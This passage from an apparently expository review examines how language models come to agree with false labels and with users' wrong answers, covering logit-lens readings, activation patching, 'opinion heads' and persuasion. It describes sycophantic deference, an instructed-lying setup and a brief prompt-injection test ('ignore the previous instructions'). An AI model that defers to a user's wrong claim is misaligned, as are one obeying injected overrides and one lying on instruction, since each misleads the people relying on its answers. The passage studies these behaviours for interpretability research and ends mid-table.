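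Prefix-matching scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. This is only a correlation, so Halawi and colleagues took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, and set their outputs to zero. The gap between correct and permuted labels shrank by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets, while accuracy under correct labels fell by only about 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads made little difference. They had chosen the heads using only the toy task, yet the effect carried over to film reviews and news stories. The gap shrank less for other misleading prompts, by 31.5% for random labels and 15.1% for the half-correct mixture.

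For the third property, they applied the logit lens to each head's output separately and subtracted the logit increase for the correct label from the increase for the permuted one. The five heads averaged 6.5 on this score, while a hundred random sets of five heads averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The difference is too large to be chance, but the score comes from the toy task. The method also rescales each head's output in isolation, so a score of 6.5 doesn't mean that a head adds 6.5 to the wrong label's final logit.

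These results are good evidence that the five heads copy false labels and that the copying lowers GPT-J's accuracy, but about 60% of the gap remains unexplained. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the components involved, or that zeroing a head may disturb the layers above it, which normally receive a nonzero output from that head. On the toy task, accuracy improved further when they zeroed 15, 35 and then 75 heads, which fits the first explanation.

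### How much the middle layers know

False examples do harm before the late layers, so Halawi and colleagues' conjecture that the model knows the right answer but outputs the wrong one can explain only part of the lost accuracy. With its late layers removed, GPT-J still scores lower under permuted labels (47.7%) than under correct ones (64.0%). That gap of 16.3 points is 58% of the full model's 28.1-point gap, so more than half of the damage is already present at layer 16. The share is 74% for GPT2-XL at layer 30 and 98% for GPT-NeoX at layer 32.

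In GPT-J, the late layers remove about 10 points, which is late override. The other 16 points are missing from the middle layers too. On those questions, the false examples may have kept the model from working out the right answer, as in redirected retrieval, or the answer may be present in a form the lens can't decode.

These figures are averages over many questions, and Halawi and colleagues don't follow individual questions from layer to layer. Still, accuracy can't fall by 10 points unless at least 10 questions in 100 go from right to wrong. The number could be higher if other questions went from wrong to right. Because of the calibration, a question can also count as right when the correct label has a higher probability than usual but isn't the model's top choice. When Halawi and colleagues repeated the analysis for GPT-J without calibration, the early layers became noisier and sometimes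 did no better than the baseline, but overthinking still appeared on most datasets.

The effect also depends on the prompt format. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 formats with GPT-J on SST-2, a collection of film reviews. Under permuted labels, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers for ten of the formats. Four showed no such pattern, and one gave poor results whatever the labels. This dependence on format would be odd if the middle-layer answer were a settled belief about the review.

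Halawi and colleagues were surprised that stopping early could help even with correct examples. They suggest that the training objective, predicting ordinary text, may not match the classification task. The late layers may therefore make classification somewhat worse even when there is no false label to copy.

### A sharper switch in a newer model

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger switch in recent models. Its prompts are simpler than those with permuted labels. All eight examples carry the label "cat", and the question describes a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks". Six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters answered "dog" at most 12% of the time. When the examples had a balanced mix of labels, the models scored between 51% and 86%.

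Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Between layers 9 and 11, the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on about 100% of the questions, but by layer 14 it did so on none of them. Halawi and colleagues' averages leave open whether individual questions switch answers. Taken at face value, Liu's result shows that practically all of them do in this one model, since accuracy couldn't otherwise fall from 100% to 0%.

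One reason for caution about the 100% is that Liu measured it only on descriptions of dogs. A lens that always favoured "dog" over "cat" at layers 9 to 11, whatever the description, would also score 100%. Liu argues that comparing the two prompts controls for such bias, because the lens and the target word are the same in both. This controls for bias in the difference between the prompts, but both score about 100% at those layers, as they would if the lens always favoured "dog". Reading the same layers for descriptions of cats after examples labelled "dog" would test for this bias. Liu ran the reversed prompts and found the same collapse in the final answers of a different family of models, but reports no lens readings for them. Under the balanced prompt, accuracy also fell from about 100% to 49% by the end, so around half of the fall happened without one-sided labels.

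Patching gives evidence independent of the lens. For each question, Liu copied the attention outputs at the last position from the balanced prompt into the all-"cat" run. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 restored 89% of the difference in the probability of "dog", which confirms that attention carries the influence of the examples. But three of those layers come before the switch seen with the lens. Some of the influence had evidently reached the last position while the lens output was still "dog", so the process isn't simply a correct answer followed by a late change.

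Individual heads were harder to isolate than in GPT-J. In Pythia-1B, patching the four best heads restored 87.6% of the difference. But zeroing the heads that most strongly promoted "cat" left the probability of "dog" near zero and lowered accuracy under the balanced prompt. Liu attributes this to backup heads taking over. A defence that relies on removing a few false induction heads might fail in such a model.

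Liu also replaced the labels with five nonsense words, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", spread across the eight examples. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on these words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The examples had no single wrong label to copy and asserted nothing false about an animal. The models seem to treat whatever words are in the label position as the permitted answers, which didn't include "dog". This isn't much like suppressing a known truth, and a person given the same examples might answer the same way.

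Those six were all base models, which aren't trained to act as assistants. The chat format reduced the effect to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has had such training, and reversed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Results from raw lists of examples may therefore not carry over to how people usually use assistants.

### Is it an error, or a different task?

Someone who read 40 film reviews, with every favourable one marked "Negative" and every unfavourable one marked "Positive", might conclude that the labels had been swapped on purpose. They would then mark the next favourable review "Negative", which would be correct given the examples. A model may be doing the same. If so, a permuted prompt is a relabelling task, and the answer that Halawi and colleagues score as wrong is the correct response to it.

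They anticipated the objection that the model just learned a relabelling and ignored what the labels mean. If that were so, they argued, labels with no meaning for the task should give the same results at every layer. They tested this by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in SST-2. Accuracy fell in the late layers in both versions, but under incorrect examples, stopping early gave better-than-chance accuracy only with the original words. They concluded that the truth of the labels matters to their results.

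The test rules out the version of the objection in which the model treats "Positive" as an arbitrary symbol, but not the version in which it first classifies the review in the ordinary way and then swaps the label. In that second version too, the middle layers should favour the true label when it is a meaningful word like "Positive", and should favour neither label when it is "A".

The letter version arguably helps the objection. "A" is the correct label for a good review only because the experimenters chose it to stand for positive. They showed the model examples that used "B" for positive, then scored its answers against their original choice. When accuracy falls below chance in such a two-way task, the model has picked up the code in its prompt. So late layers shift the answer towards the examples even where there is no truth to override. A preliminary test with GPT-NeoX also suggests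 this. Halawi and colleagues inserted an order to ignore the previous instructions and output "NONE", and decoding at layer 20 again outperformed the full model, although the inserted text stated nothing false.

It is less clear from their behaviour whether models adopt swapped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight newer models of 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples with flipped labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90.4% of SST-2 reviews correctly with no examples. With flipped examples, it classified 47.4% correctly and gave the flipped label for the other 52.6%. A model that had adopted the swap would have given the flipped label nearly every time, and one that had treated the examples as mistakes would have stayed near 90%. On a four-topic news dataset, it gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the flipped one 20.8%, so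 more than a third of its answers were neither.

Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't relabel from examples alone. But his prompts also included an instruction to classify each review's sentiment, which contradicts the examples, and the effect of the flipped labels was still growing as he added more. One example lowered scores on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered them by more than 40. He cites earlier work in which models on the scale of GPT-3 eventually adopted flipped labels while smaller ones did not. If that is the trend, following false examples is partly a skill that grows with model size.

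*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about small models. Models had to infer the new relationship from flipped labels and were scored on the flipped answer. All of them learned to do this, including Mamba2-1.3B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary of the text instead of using attention. GPT-J may use false induction heads to follow flipped labels, but a model can evidently follow them without attention heads.

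### Adding one to every sum

The strongest support for the relabelling account comes from arithmetic. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the answer is 6 by ordinary addition but 7 if the model follows the examples. All six models tested learned to follow the examples to some extent, and the best were almost perfect after eight examples.

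They compared logit-lens readings from Gemma-2 (9B), which has 42 layers, for this prompt and for a prompt of correct sums. The readings began to diverge clearly after layer 25. This supports their view that the model does the ordinary addition first and adds the one in later layers. Late override also produces this pattern in logit-lens readings.

To trace the change, they used path patching, a version of activation patching that follows an effect along a chosen route through the model. It led them to three groups of heads:

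1. At each example's answer, previous-token heads look back at the equals sign, where the model had been expecting 2, say, and register that 3 came instead.
2. At the final equals sign, "function induction" heads look back at the example answers and bring forward the instruction to add one.
3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the rest of the computation.

The second group attends to positions similar to those that false induction heads attend to, but it can't be copying an answer, because 7 doesn't have to appear anywhere in the prompt. Different heads do different parts of the operation. For example, given a digit *x*, one head raises the score of *x* + 1 and another lowers the score of *x*.

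Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with outputs from the run with correct sums. Accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Setting the outputs of the six function induction heads to zero, the method Halawi and colleagues had used in GPT-J, gave the same result as replacing them.

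Removing these heads to reduce false answers would also harm the model's performance on some legitimate tasks. In a simple cipher, the examples replace each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet, so that *c* becomes *e*. Removing the six heads greatly reduced the model's accuracy on this cipher and on multiple-choice questions where the examples moved every answer on by one letter. The model kept some ability in both tasks, so other components must help.

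They also tested addition in base 8, where the digits run from 0 to 7 and 25 + 16 is 43 rather than the base-10 answer, 41. On sums where the two bases give different answers, Gemma-2 was right only about 15% of the time, and without the six heads it never adjusted for base 8. Removing the heads to make the model more truthful about 3 + 3 would therefore also remove what little ability it had in base 8.

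If 41 is readable at a middle layer when the model answers 43 to 25 + 16, it is an intermediate result, not a belief the model is concealing. Ye and colleagues describe Halawi and colleagues' prompts in the same way, with the model first classifying the text and then permuting the label according to the examples. They consider their findings consistent with Halawi and colleagues', and warn that zeroing false induction heads could damage useful abilities.

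The comparison is limited because Ye and colleagues worked with different models and didn't test whether GPT-J's five heads are also used for ciphers or other legitimate tasks. Removing the heads from GPT-J reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were correct, but those prompts didn't require a second step, so this kind of damage couldn't have shown up. A base-8 prompt is also correct in base 8, whereas a good review marked "Negative" is mislabelled on any ordinary reading of the word. That difference matters for judging the output and for deciding whether following false examples could ever count as lying. It doesn't help with interpreting the layers, because the lens can show a different answer replacing a true one in either case.

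Ye and colleagues speculate that deference to users may have a similar structure, with the model picking up a "belief-modifying" function from the conversation and applying it to its answers. They didn't test this. A user's remark such as "I believe it is Sydney" differs importantly from forty mislabelled reviews because it is a claim about the world that the model could accept or reject, rather than a pattern to continue.

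## A user who states or presses a wrong answer

A user's "I believe it is Sydney" could change the model's answer through late override or redirected retrieval. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether the correct answer ever leads at a middle layer in the run with the user's opinion in the prompt. Comparing that run with one without the opinion isn't enough, because the two runs' readings diverge at some layer in both cases.

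### Where the preference splits

Wang and colleagues' experiment is the usual reference for late override. They gave seven models of roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects. Before each question, they placed a user's opinion naming a randomly chosen wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The average overstates sycophantic agreement in the strict sense because it includes questions a model would have got wrong anyway.

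To find the layer where the preference changes, they applied the logit lens and converted the four answer logits into a Decision Score. For an option *x*, it is

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min + ε)

where l_x is the option's logit at that layer, l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. These invented logits show what the score leaves out:

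| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5: logit | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Layer 5: probability | 0.249 | 0.254 | 0.251 | 0.246 |
| Layer 5: Decision Score | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Layer 30: logit | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Layer 30: probability | 0.002 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| Layer 30: Decision Score | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The options are nearly tied at layer 5 and one is almost certain at layer 30, but the scores are identical at both layers because the top option always scores 1 and the bottom one 0, however small the gap. Averaged over many questions, the score shows which option tends to rank higher, but not by how much.

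In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correct answer and the user's answer have similar scores through the first ten layers, whether or not the prompt includes the user's opinion. Around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer begins to score higher if the prompt leaves out the opinion, and the user's answer begins to score higher if the prompt includes it.

*When Truth Is Overridden* describes this in its title and conclusions as an override of learned knowledge. But Wang and colleagues also report that, with the opinion present, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer" because the opinion prevents one from emerging, which is redirected retrieval. The Decision Score's flaw strengthens this finding, because a score that magnifies small leads should have shown the correct answer ahead if it had regularly led slightly at a middle layer. These readings don't show one answer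 replacing another, though "override" is still fair in the looser sense that a remark in the prompt outweighs what the model learned in training.

They also measured the KL divergence between the lens's outputs for the two prompts, which peaks at around layer 23 in the same model. They interpret this peak as a second stage, in which a deeper change of representation follows the change of preference. A simpler explanation may be that the divergence covers the entire vocabulary, so a change in the ranking of four letters hardly affects it until those letters have a large share of the probability.

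Their patching experiment doesn't locate the effect either. They say they patched at the layer where the divergence peaks, but for this model they give that layer as 32 rather than 23. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a patch there replaces the vector the model is about to decode. Inserting the plain run's vector reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. A patch at the last layer would have this kind of effect no matter where in the model the opinion had changed the answer.

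### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues distinguished between the model taking in the user's opinion and choosing an answer, which the logit lens does not separate. They compared a plain run, a "deceptive" run in which the user gives a wrong opinion, and a run in which two answer labels are swapped. Suppose the correct answer is helium, labelled D, and hydrogen is labelled B. In the deceptive run, the user believes the answer is B. In the label-swapped run, the user gives no opinion, but helium is now labelled B. The model answers B in both runs, in the first because it defers to the user and in the second because B is correct.

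They then copied the plain run's vector at the last position into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, the patch had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17 (they number the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0 to 31). The model selects a letter at this point, a step they call answer retrieval. In the deceptive run, the patch began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. So for about five layers, the last position contains something from the user's remark that will change the answer, while the logit lens still gives every letter a probability of about 0.25. They call this earlier step opinion registration.

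In the plain run, the correct answer is still at 0.23 at layer 16 and passes 0.4 at layer 17. In the deceptive run, the user's answer rises after layer 16, without the correct answer leading first. The late divergence that Wang and colleagues found is therefore probably the point at which *any* answer becomes readable, and the user's opinion has already reached the last position by then.

Patching single attention heads revealed two groups. Before layer 17, certain heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, affect the answer in the deceptive run but have little effect in the label-swapped one. From layer 17 on, a set of answer retrieval heads matters in both runs, and their effects in the two runs are closely correlated (0.85, against 0.26 for the early heads). Probes could decode the correct answer from the retrieval heads' outputs in the plain run and the user's answer in the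 deceptive run. Evidently the same heads retrieve the answer in both cases, and the user's opinion changes which answer they retrieve.

An opinion head could be supplying the answer itself or only a reference to it, such as "the option the user named". One experiment tested this by inserting a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. If the output contained the answer, the model should have become more likely to give that answer to the unrelated question. This happened with retrieval heads, but the effect of opinion heads was only about a fifth as large. Most of what an opinion head contributes seems usable only in its original prompt, where later heads can look up what it refers to.

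Changing a few heads was enough to reverse the effect. In Llama, replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with those from the plain run cut agreement from 100% to 13.5%. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B spread the opinion over more heads, and replacing ten cut agreement to 18.6% and 23.0%. Setting a single head's output to zero in Llama raised accuracy under the wrong opinion by up to 44 points and lowered plain accuracy by at most 6. Zeroing the best single head in the other two models raised accuracy under the wrong opinion by 16 and 18 points. So the model can still retrieve the correct answer, and the later layers usually do so once a few early heads stop passing on the opinion.

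Eight of the ten strongest early heads in Llama stayed the same when the questions had no answer letters, when the user rejected a correct first answer and proposed a different one, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for instance by referring to hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element. In the last case there is no shared word for a head to copy, which distinguishes opinion heads from the false induction heads that repeat wrong labels.

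Seven of these ten heads are also among the strongest early heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, so most of them predate the training that turned the model into an assistant. But the ten heads' average effect is less than half as large in the base version (0.051) as in the assistant version (0.116). The retrieval heads have nearly the same effect in both versions (0.117 and 0.118). Assistant training seems to have made the model more responsive to a stated answer without changing how it looks answers up.

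### What the choice of questions does to the result

All of this describes questions on which the model gave in. Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 questions from 15 subjects in science, medicine and engineering, and kept a question only if it passed four tests:

1. The model answers correctly in the plain run.
2. It still follows the correct answer when that answer trades labels with each of the other three.
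3. It still follows the correct answer when the texts trade places and the labels stay put.
4. At least one of the three wrong opinions makes the model rank that option above the correct one.

The second and third tests remove lucky guesses, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the wrong answers. The fourth removes the questions on which the model resists the user's opinion. In Llama, 32.8% of the questions that passed the first three tests also passed the fourth, and the other two-thirds were dropped from the analysis. The results therefore don't show what happens inside the model when it resists. The opinion heads may deliver the same reference and the retrieval heads not use it, or the opinion may reach the last position only weakly or not at all.

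When several wrong opinions worked, they used the one that worked best. This selects the cases where the correct answer lost most clearly and leaves out closer ones, in which it might lead for a few layers before losing. The curves are also averages, so they could hide a minority of late overrides. The 32.8% counts questions where *any* of three opinions worked, so a single opinion chosen at random would work less often.

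They also left out mathematics, reasoning that computing an answer probably works differently from looking one up. In Ye and colleagues' off-by-one sums, the model appeared to do the ordinary addition first and then change the result in later layers. So when a user insists that 3 + 3 is 7, a model might compute 6 and override it in later layers, even if the same model only redirects its retrieval when a user insists that an answer is hydrogen.

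### A persuasive argument redirects attention

A user can also argue for the wrong answer. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) paired each of 489 factual questions with nine short passages that defend the same wrong option by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. They told the models to put factual accuracy above agreeing with the user. On questions they had answered correctly without a passage, the models still switched to the wrong option between 30% (Gemma-3-12B) and 55% (OLMo-2-7B) of the time.

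Much of the effect depended on very few heads. In Llama-3-8B, restoring the normal output of one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 47.28 percentage points, compared with 12.00 for the next most effective head. Sun and colleagues call heads like the first one "decision heads" and found that they do little more than copy the identity of whichever option they attend to into the last position.

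They tested this by replacing only the head's attention weights with those from the normal run, without changing the content the head read under persuasion. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.10 points, nearly as much as replacing the head's whole output. So persuasion affects this head mainly by changing which option it attends to.

Working backwards, they found what directs the attention. The vector at each option has a component along one particular direction, and the option with the largest component tends to receive the most attention. When they increased this component for a chosen option, as the decision head reads it, the models selected that option more often. Heads in earlier layers attend to keywords in the user's argument and alter the component at the options. The sequence is thus:

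1. Early heads pick up keywords from the argument.
2. They change the vectors at the answer options.
3. The decision head attends to the wrong option as a result.
4. It copies that option to the last position, and the model outputs it.

At no step does the model fetch the correct answer and then discard it. This is redirected retrieval in its clearest form.

The option vectors also still contain the information needed for a correct choice. Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the way decision heads read these vectors. On new questions, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and kept at least 95% of the answers the model had got right without persuasion. The correction may detect the true option, or it may only detect which option the user is promoting. In the second case, discounting that option would be enough for the model to select the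 right one by its ordinary process.

Both groups place the choice of answer in Llama at layer 17, but Chen and colleagues trace the user's influence to the last position, while Sun and colleagues trace it to the positions holding the options. The order of the prompt might partly explain the difference. In Sun and colleagues' prompts, the user argues first and lists the options afterwards, so the positions holding the options can attend back to the argument. An opinion that comes after the options can't change their vectors, because attention only runs backwards, so it has to affect the answer through other positions.

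Their account of persuasion as a sudden jump between answers, with no gradual loss of confidence, warrants some caution. For the patching experiments, they kept only cases in which the chosen option led by at least 0.10 in probability both before and after persuasion, which excluded the close calls where hesitation would be easiest to see. In Llama-3-8B, this left 277 of 1,179 prompt pairs.

### Whether an expert's hint erases the correct answer

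The strongest claim that a correct answer disappears comes from a study of medical authority. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, used questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a hint after the options, saying that a person of some rank thinks the answer is B, for example. The ranks were first-year medical student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician, and all four endorsed the same wrong letter. The physician did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The lower the rank, the smaller the drop. (The paper describes these as questions the models got right without a hint, yet gives accuracy without a hint as roughly 60%, so it isn't clear which questions the percentages cover.)

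Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens to find the first layer from which the hinted answer stays ahead of the correct one by at least 0.05. This layer was 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. They conclude that the hint "actively" erases the correct answer there.

But Chen and colleagues found that, with no opinion in the prompt, the correct answer also first becomes readable at layers 17 and 28 in the same Llama and Gemma models. The hinted answer seems to appear where the correct one would have appeared, and the lens results suggest there was hardly any correct answer for it to erase.

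Their probes look like better evidence. They trained the probes to read the correct letter from runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with one. They report that probe accuracy drops from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after the critical depth on questions where the model followed the hint. Taken at face value, this is a late override, where the probes can recover the correct answer at one layer but not at a slightly later one.

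The 0.05 is puzzling because a probe that found no trace of the correct answer should score about 0.25, the rate for guessing among four letters. To do much worse, it has to detect something systematically different from the correct answer, probably the letter the model is about to give. When a model gets a question right without a hint, that letter is also the correct one, so training on those runs can't teach a probe to tell the two apart. When the hint changes the model's choice, the probe outputs the new choice and gets the question wrong. Joswin and colleagues note that the hinted answer now occupies the part of the vector that the probe learned to read. The correct answer could still survive in another part.

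They argue that a non-linear probe would have found it there, but they trained that probe on the same unhinted runs, so it couldn't have learned a different encoding. It would be fairer to train a probe to read the correct answer from hinted runs, then test it on new questions. The high accuracy before the drop is also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' patching experiment, in which vectors from below layer 17 in Llama barely affected which letter the model chose in the label-swapped run. If a probe can read the correct letter that early, the model doesn't appear to be using it yet.

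In another test, Joswin and colleagues computed the difference between the hinted and unhinted vectors for each question and added it to the unhinted run. Between 63% and 82% of the answers changed to the hinted letter. Adding the difference to the unhinted vector gives exactly the hinted vector, so the test is equivalent to activation patching. It shows that, at this depth, the last position already contains most of what decides the answer, whether or not anything was erased. Adding the average difference over all questions had almost no effect, and they infer that there is no general "trust more" direction. Averaging may also have cancelled out information about the hinted letter, which varied from question to question.

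### Why rank matters in one study and not in another

Wang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about authority. They wrote prompts in which the user claimed to be a beginner, intermediate or expert, and report that this changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model, though their own table shows a 7-point rise for Pythia-6.9B. They argue that models don't represent expertise internally.

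Joswin and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference. Their ranks are real institutional positions, the experts work in the field of the question, and the prompt reports the expert's view in the third person, whereas anyone can claim expertise in the first person. Wang and colleagues' data support the last of these. They also ran third-person versions ("they believe"), which lowered agreement by 13.6 points on average. In those versions, expertise does matter to the four instruction-tuned models:

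| Third-person opinion: agreement (%) | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.5 | 31.6 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 37.6 | 35.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.5 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 51.4 | 56.0 | 60.6 |

The three models without instruction tuning show no consistent rise. So the claim that models ignore expertise holds, at most, when users assert their own expertise, and discounting those assertions may be reasonable.

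Prompt order differs too, since Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question and Joswin and colleagues put it after. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) tested order alone by moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end, with the wording unchanged. Agreement rose in all five models tested, by as much as 9.9 points, though by only 2.6 in Llama-3.0-8B. Order can therefore make a hint more effective, but it doesn't explain why a physician's claim would have more influence than a student's in the same position.

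### "Are you sure?"

A user can press the model without proposing an answer. Chen and colleagues let the model answer correctly, then had the user reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of questions and Mistral on 10.7%. Gemma did so on 0.8%, or only 12 questions, too few to analyse.

Here the user names no option for an opinion head to refer to, and the heads involved are mostly different. In Llama, only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several of the new heads encode the original correct answer during the second reply, and replacing their outputs with those from the first round moves the model back towards that answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer, which allows the model to give another answer.

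Of all the forms of pressure, this comes closest to a model having the right answer and suppressing it. It still differs from a late override because these early heads are below the layer where Llama retrieves its answer, and whatever they do happens before a new answer becomes readable.

The model has just given the correct answer, so a head could encode it by attending to that earlier reply. Because the experiment included only questions that the model first answered correctly, we can't tell whether the head suppresses what the model has worked out to be true or whatever it answered last time. If the same heads also encoded and suppressed *wrong* first answers, the signal would have little to do with truth. The heads would be part of a general mechanism for changing an answer after a complaint, which would sometimes be useful.

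### When the model reasons in writing

So far the model has had to answer at once. When it writes out its reasoning first, the answer can also change between one token and the next. Feng and colleagues followed this in three open models by dividing the written reasoning into ten equal parts. At each point they cut the text off, added "Therefore, the best answer is (" and used the tuned lens to compare two logits at every layer:

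ΔL = logit of the answer given without the user's opinion − logit of the answer the user favours

A positive value means the model would keep its own answer if it had to stop there, and a negative value means it would agree with the user. The model's own answer need not be correct.

They sorted the cases by what the model answered with and without reasoning. When the model agreed with the user both ways, its preference for the user's answer grew stronger as it reasoned. When reasoning switched the model from agreeing to resisting, ΔL rose from negative to positive, and when reasoning switched it the other way, ΔL fell. When the model resisted both ways, ΔL stayed positive and fairly stable.

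Feng and colleagues conclude that deference develops during reasoning and isn't fixed when the model reads the prompt. Part of this pattern comes from how the cases were sorted, since a case in which the model agrees without reasoning but resists with it has to start near one answer and end at the other. But the existence of such cases does support the conclusion, and there are many. On questions with a correct answer, when the user stated an opinion, reasoning changed 332 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. For Gemma-2-9B the numbers were 147 and 89.

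Reasoning usually helped models keep a correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 38.3% of its correct answers for the user's opinion when it answered directly and 8.2% when it reasoned first. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 50.5% to 25.1%, but the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, rose from 8.1% to 17.2%. When they answered directly, all the models abandoned incorrect answers more readily than correct ones, which suggests that pressure has the most effect where the model is least certain.

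The model's written reasoning is also evidence. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o classify reasoning that ended in agreement with the user. On questions with a correct answer, the most common flaw was inconsistency, in which the reasoning supports another answer or none and the conclusion abruptly adopts the user's. In an example from Joswin and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B correctly reasoned that a diabetic patient's urine would contain little bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, which listed bicarbonate as raised. Joswin and colleagues describe a hint's effect on knowledge as erasure, but in this example the model still stated the correct fact before choosing an answer that contradicted it.

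Here the model does produce something correct first and abandon it later, but this happens over many forward passes, whereas a late override happens between the layers of a single pass. A model may write most of a correct solution before adopting the user's wrong answer, even if the correct answer never leads at a middle layer when the model answers directly.

### Which kinds of pressure fit which account

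When a user names a wrong answer, the evidence favours redirected retrieval. This is true whether the user gives a letter, a name or a description, and whether the opinion comes with the question or after the model's first reply. The same account fits persuasive arguments, where the evidence for each step is strongest. It probably fits an expert's hint too, although the probe results would be evidence of a late override if someone showed that the probes track the correct answer and not the model's choice.

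These experiments look more like the alternative run, in which "Canberra" never gets ahead, than like the invented Canberra trace. In that run the model hasn't settled on the correct answer at any middle layer, so the simplest argument for calling the reply a lie doesn't apply. The false examples in GPT-J's prompts remain a better case for late override, at least for the roughly ten points of accuracy that its late layers removed.

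The case where a user asks "Are you sure?" fits neither account well. As in an override, the model's original answer is present and something works against it, but this happens before the model retrieves its new answer. A model can reverse a correct conclusion in its written reasoning, though that reversal is spread over many forward passes.

All of the layer-by-layer evidence comes from models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and nearly all of it from multiple-choice questions. It concerns only which answer the model is heading for. A model could retrieve the user's answer from the start and still represent, elsewhere in its vectors, that the user's statement is false. Pandey argues for this, citing attention heads that are active both when a model defers to a user and when it lies.

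## Signals that a claim is false while the model agrees with it

Many people who couldn't name the capital of Australia can tell that it isn't Vienna. Rejecting a claim takes less knowledge than producing the right answer, so a language model may register that "Sydney" is wrong even if a user's opinion stops it from retrieving "Canberra". The logit lens could miss this, because a signal that the claim is false doesn't have to raise any city's score.

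Here, "registering an error" means that some internal vector differs depending on whether the claim is false. Chen and colleagues use "opinion registration" for something different, in which the user's opinion reaches the last position whether it is right or wrong.

### The same heads for a user's error and a false statement

In an April 2026 preprint, Pandey argues that models register that a claim is false and agree with it anyway. He studied twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions in two formats. In the first, a user says what they believe the answer is and then asks, "Am I correct?" In the second, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. Each format had a version with the wrong answer and a version with the right one.

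To rank the attention heads, he averaged what each head adds to the last position in the wrong version and in the right version, and measured the length of the difference:

write-norm = ‖average output when wrong − average output when right‖

Suppose a head's average output is (3, 1) for wrong answers and (0, −3) for right ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the head scores 5. A head that averages (8, 8) in both cases has a larger output but scores 0, because its average output is the same for right and wrong answers.

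He then compared the top heads for the two formats, selecting roughly the square root of each model's total number of heads. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same for both formats, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The two formats used different questions, so shared subject matter can't explain the overlap. When he replaced the true-or-false task with one that didn't require judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell to 5 of 15.

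A large write-norm shows that a head's output differs, but not that the difference affects the answer. Pandey tested this in three of the smaller models by patching one head at a time and ranking the heads by their effect. The top 15 lists for the two formats shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is well above chance, but it is weak evidence that the same heads do both jobs in that model. The evidence is much stronger for Gemma-2-2B, where he also patched 275 connections between components and found that their effects in the two formats correlated at 0.993.

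Pandey calls the true-or-false task "factual lying", although the model has only read a statement and has not yet replied. He uses "lying" in a mechanistic sense, to mean a signal that separates true from false assertions, and says this is "not a claim about phenomenal knowing or intent". To compare this with something closer to ordinary lying, he told seven models that they were dishonest assistants and had to assert a wrong answer. The table shows how many top heads each task shares with the user-opinion prompts.

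| Model | Top heads compared | Shared with judging statements | Shared with instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
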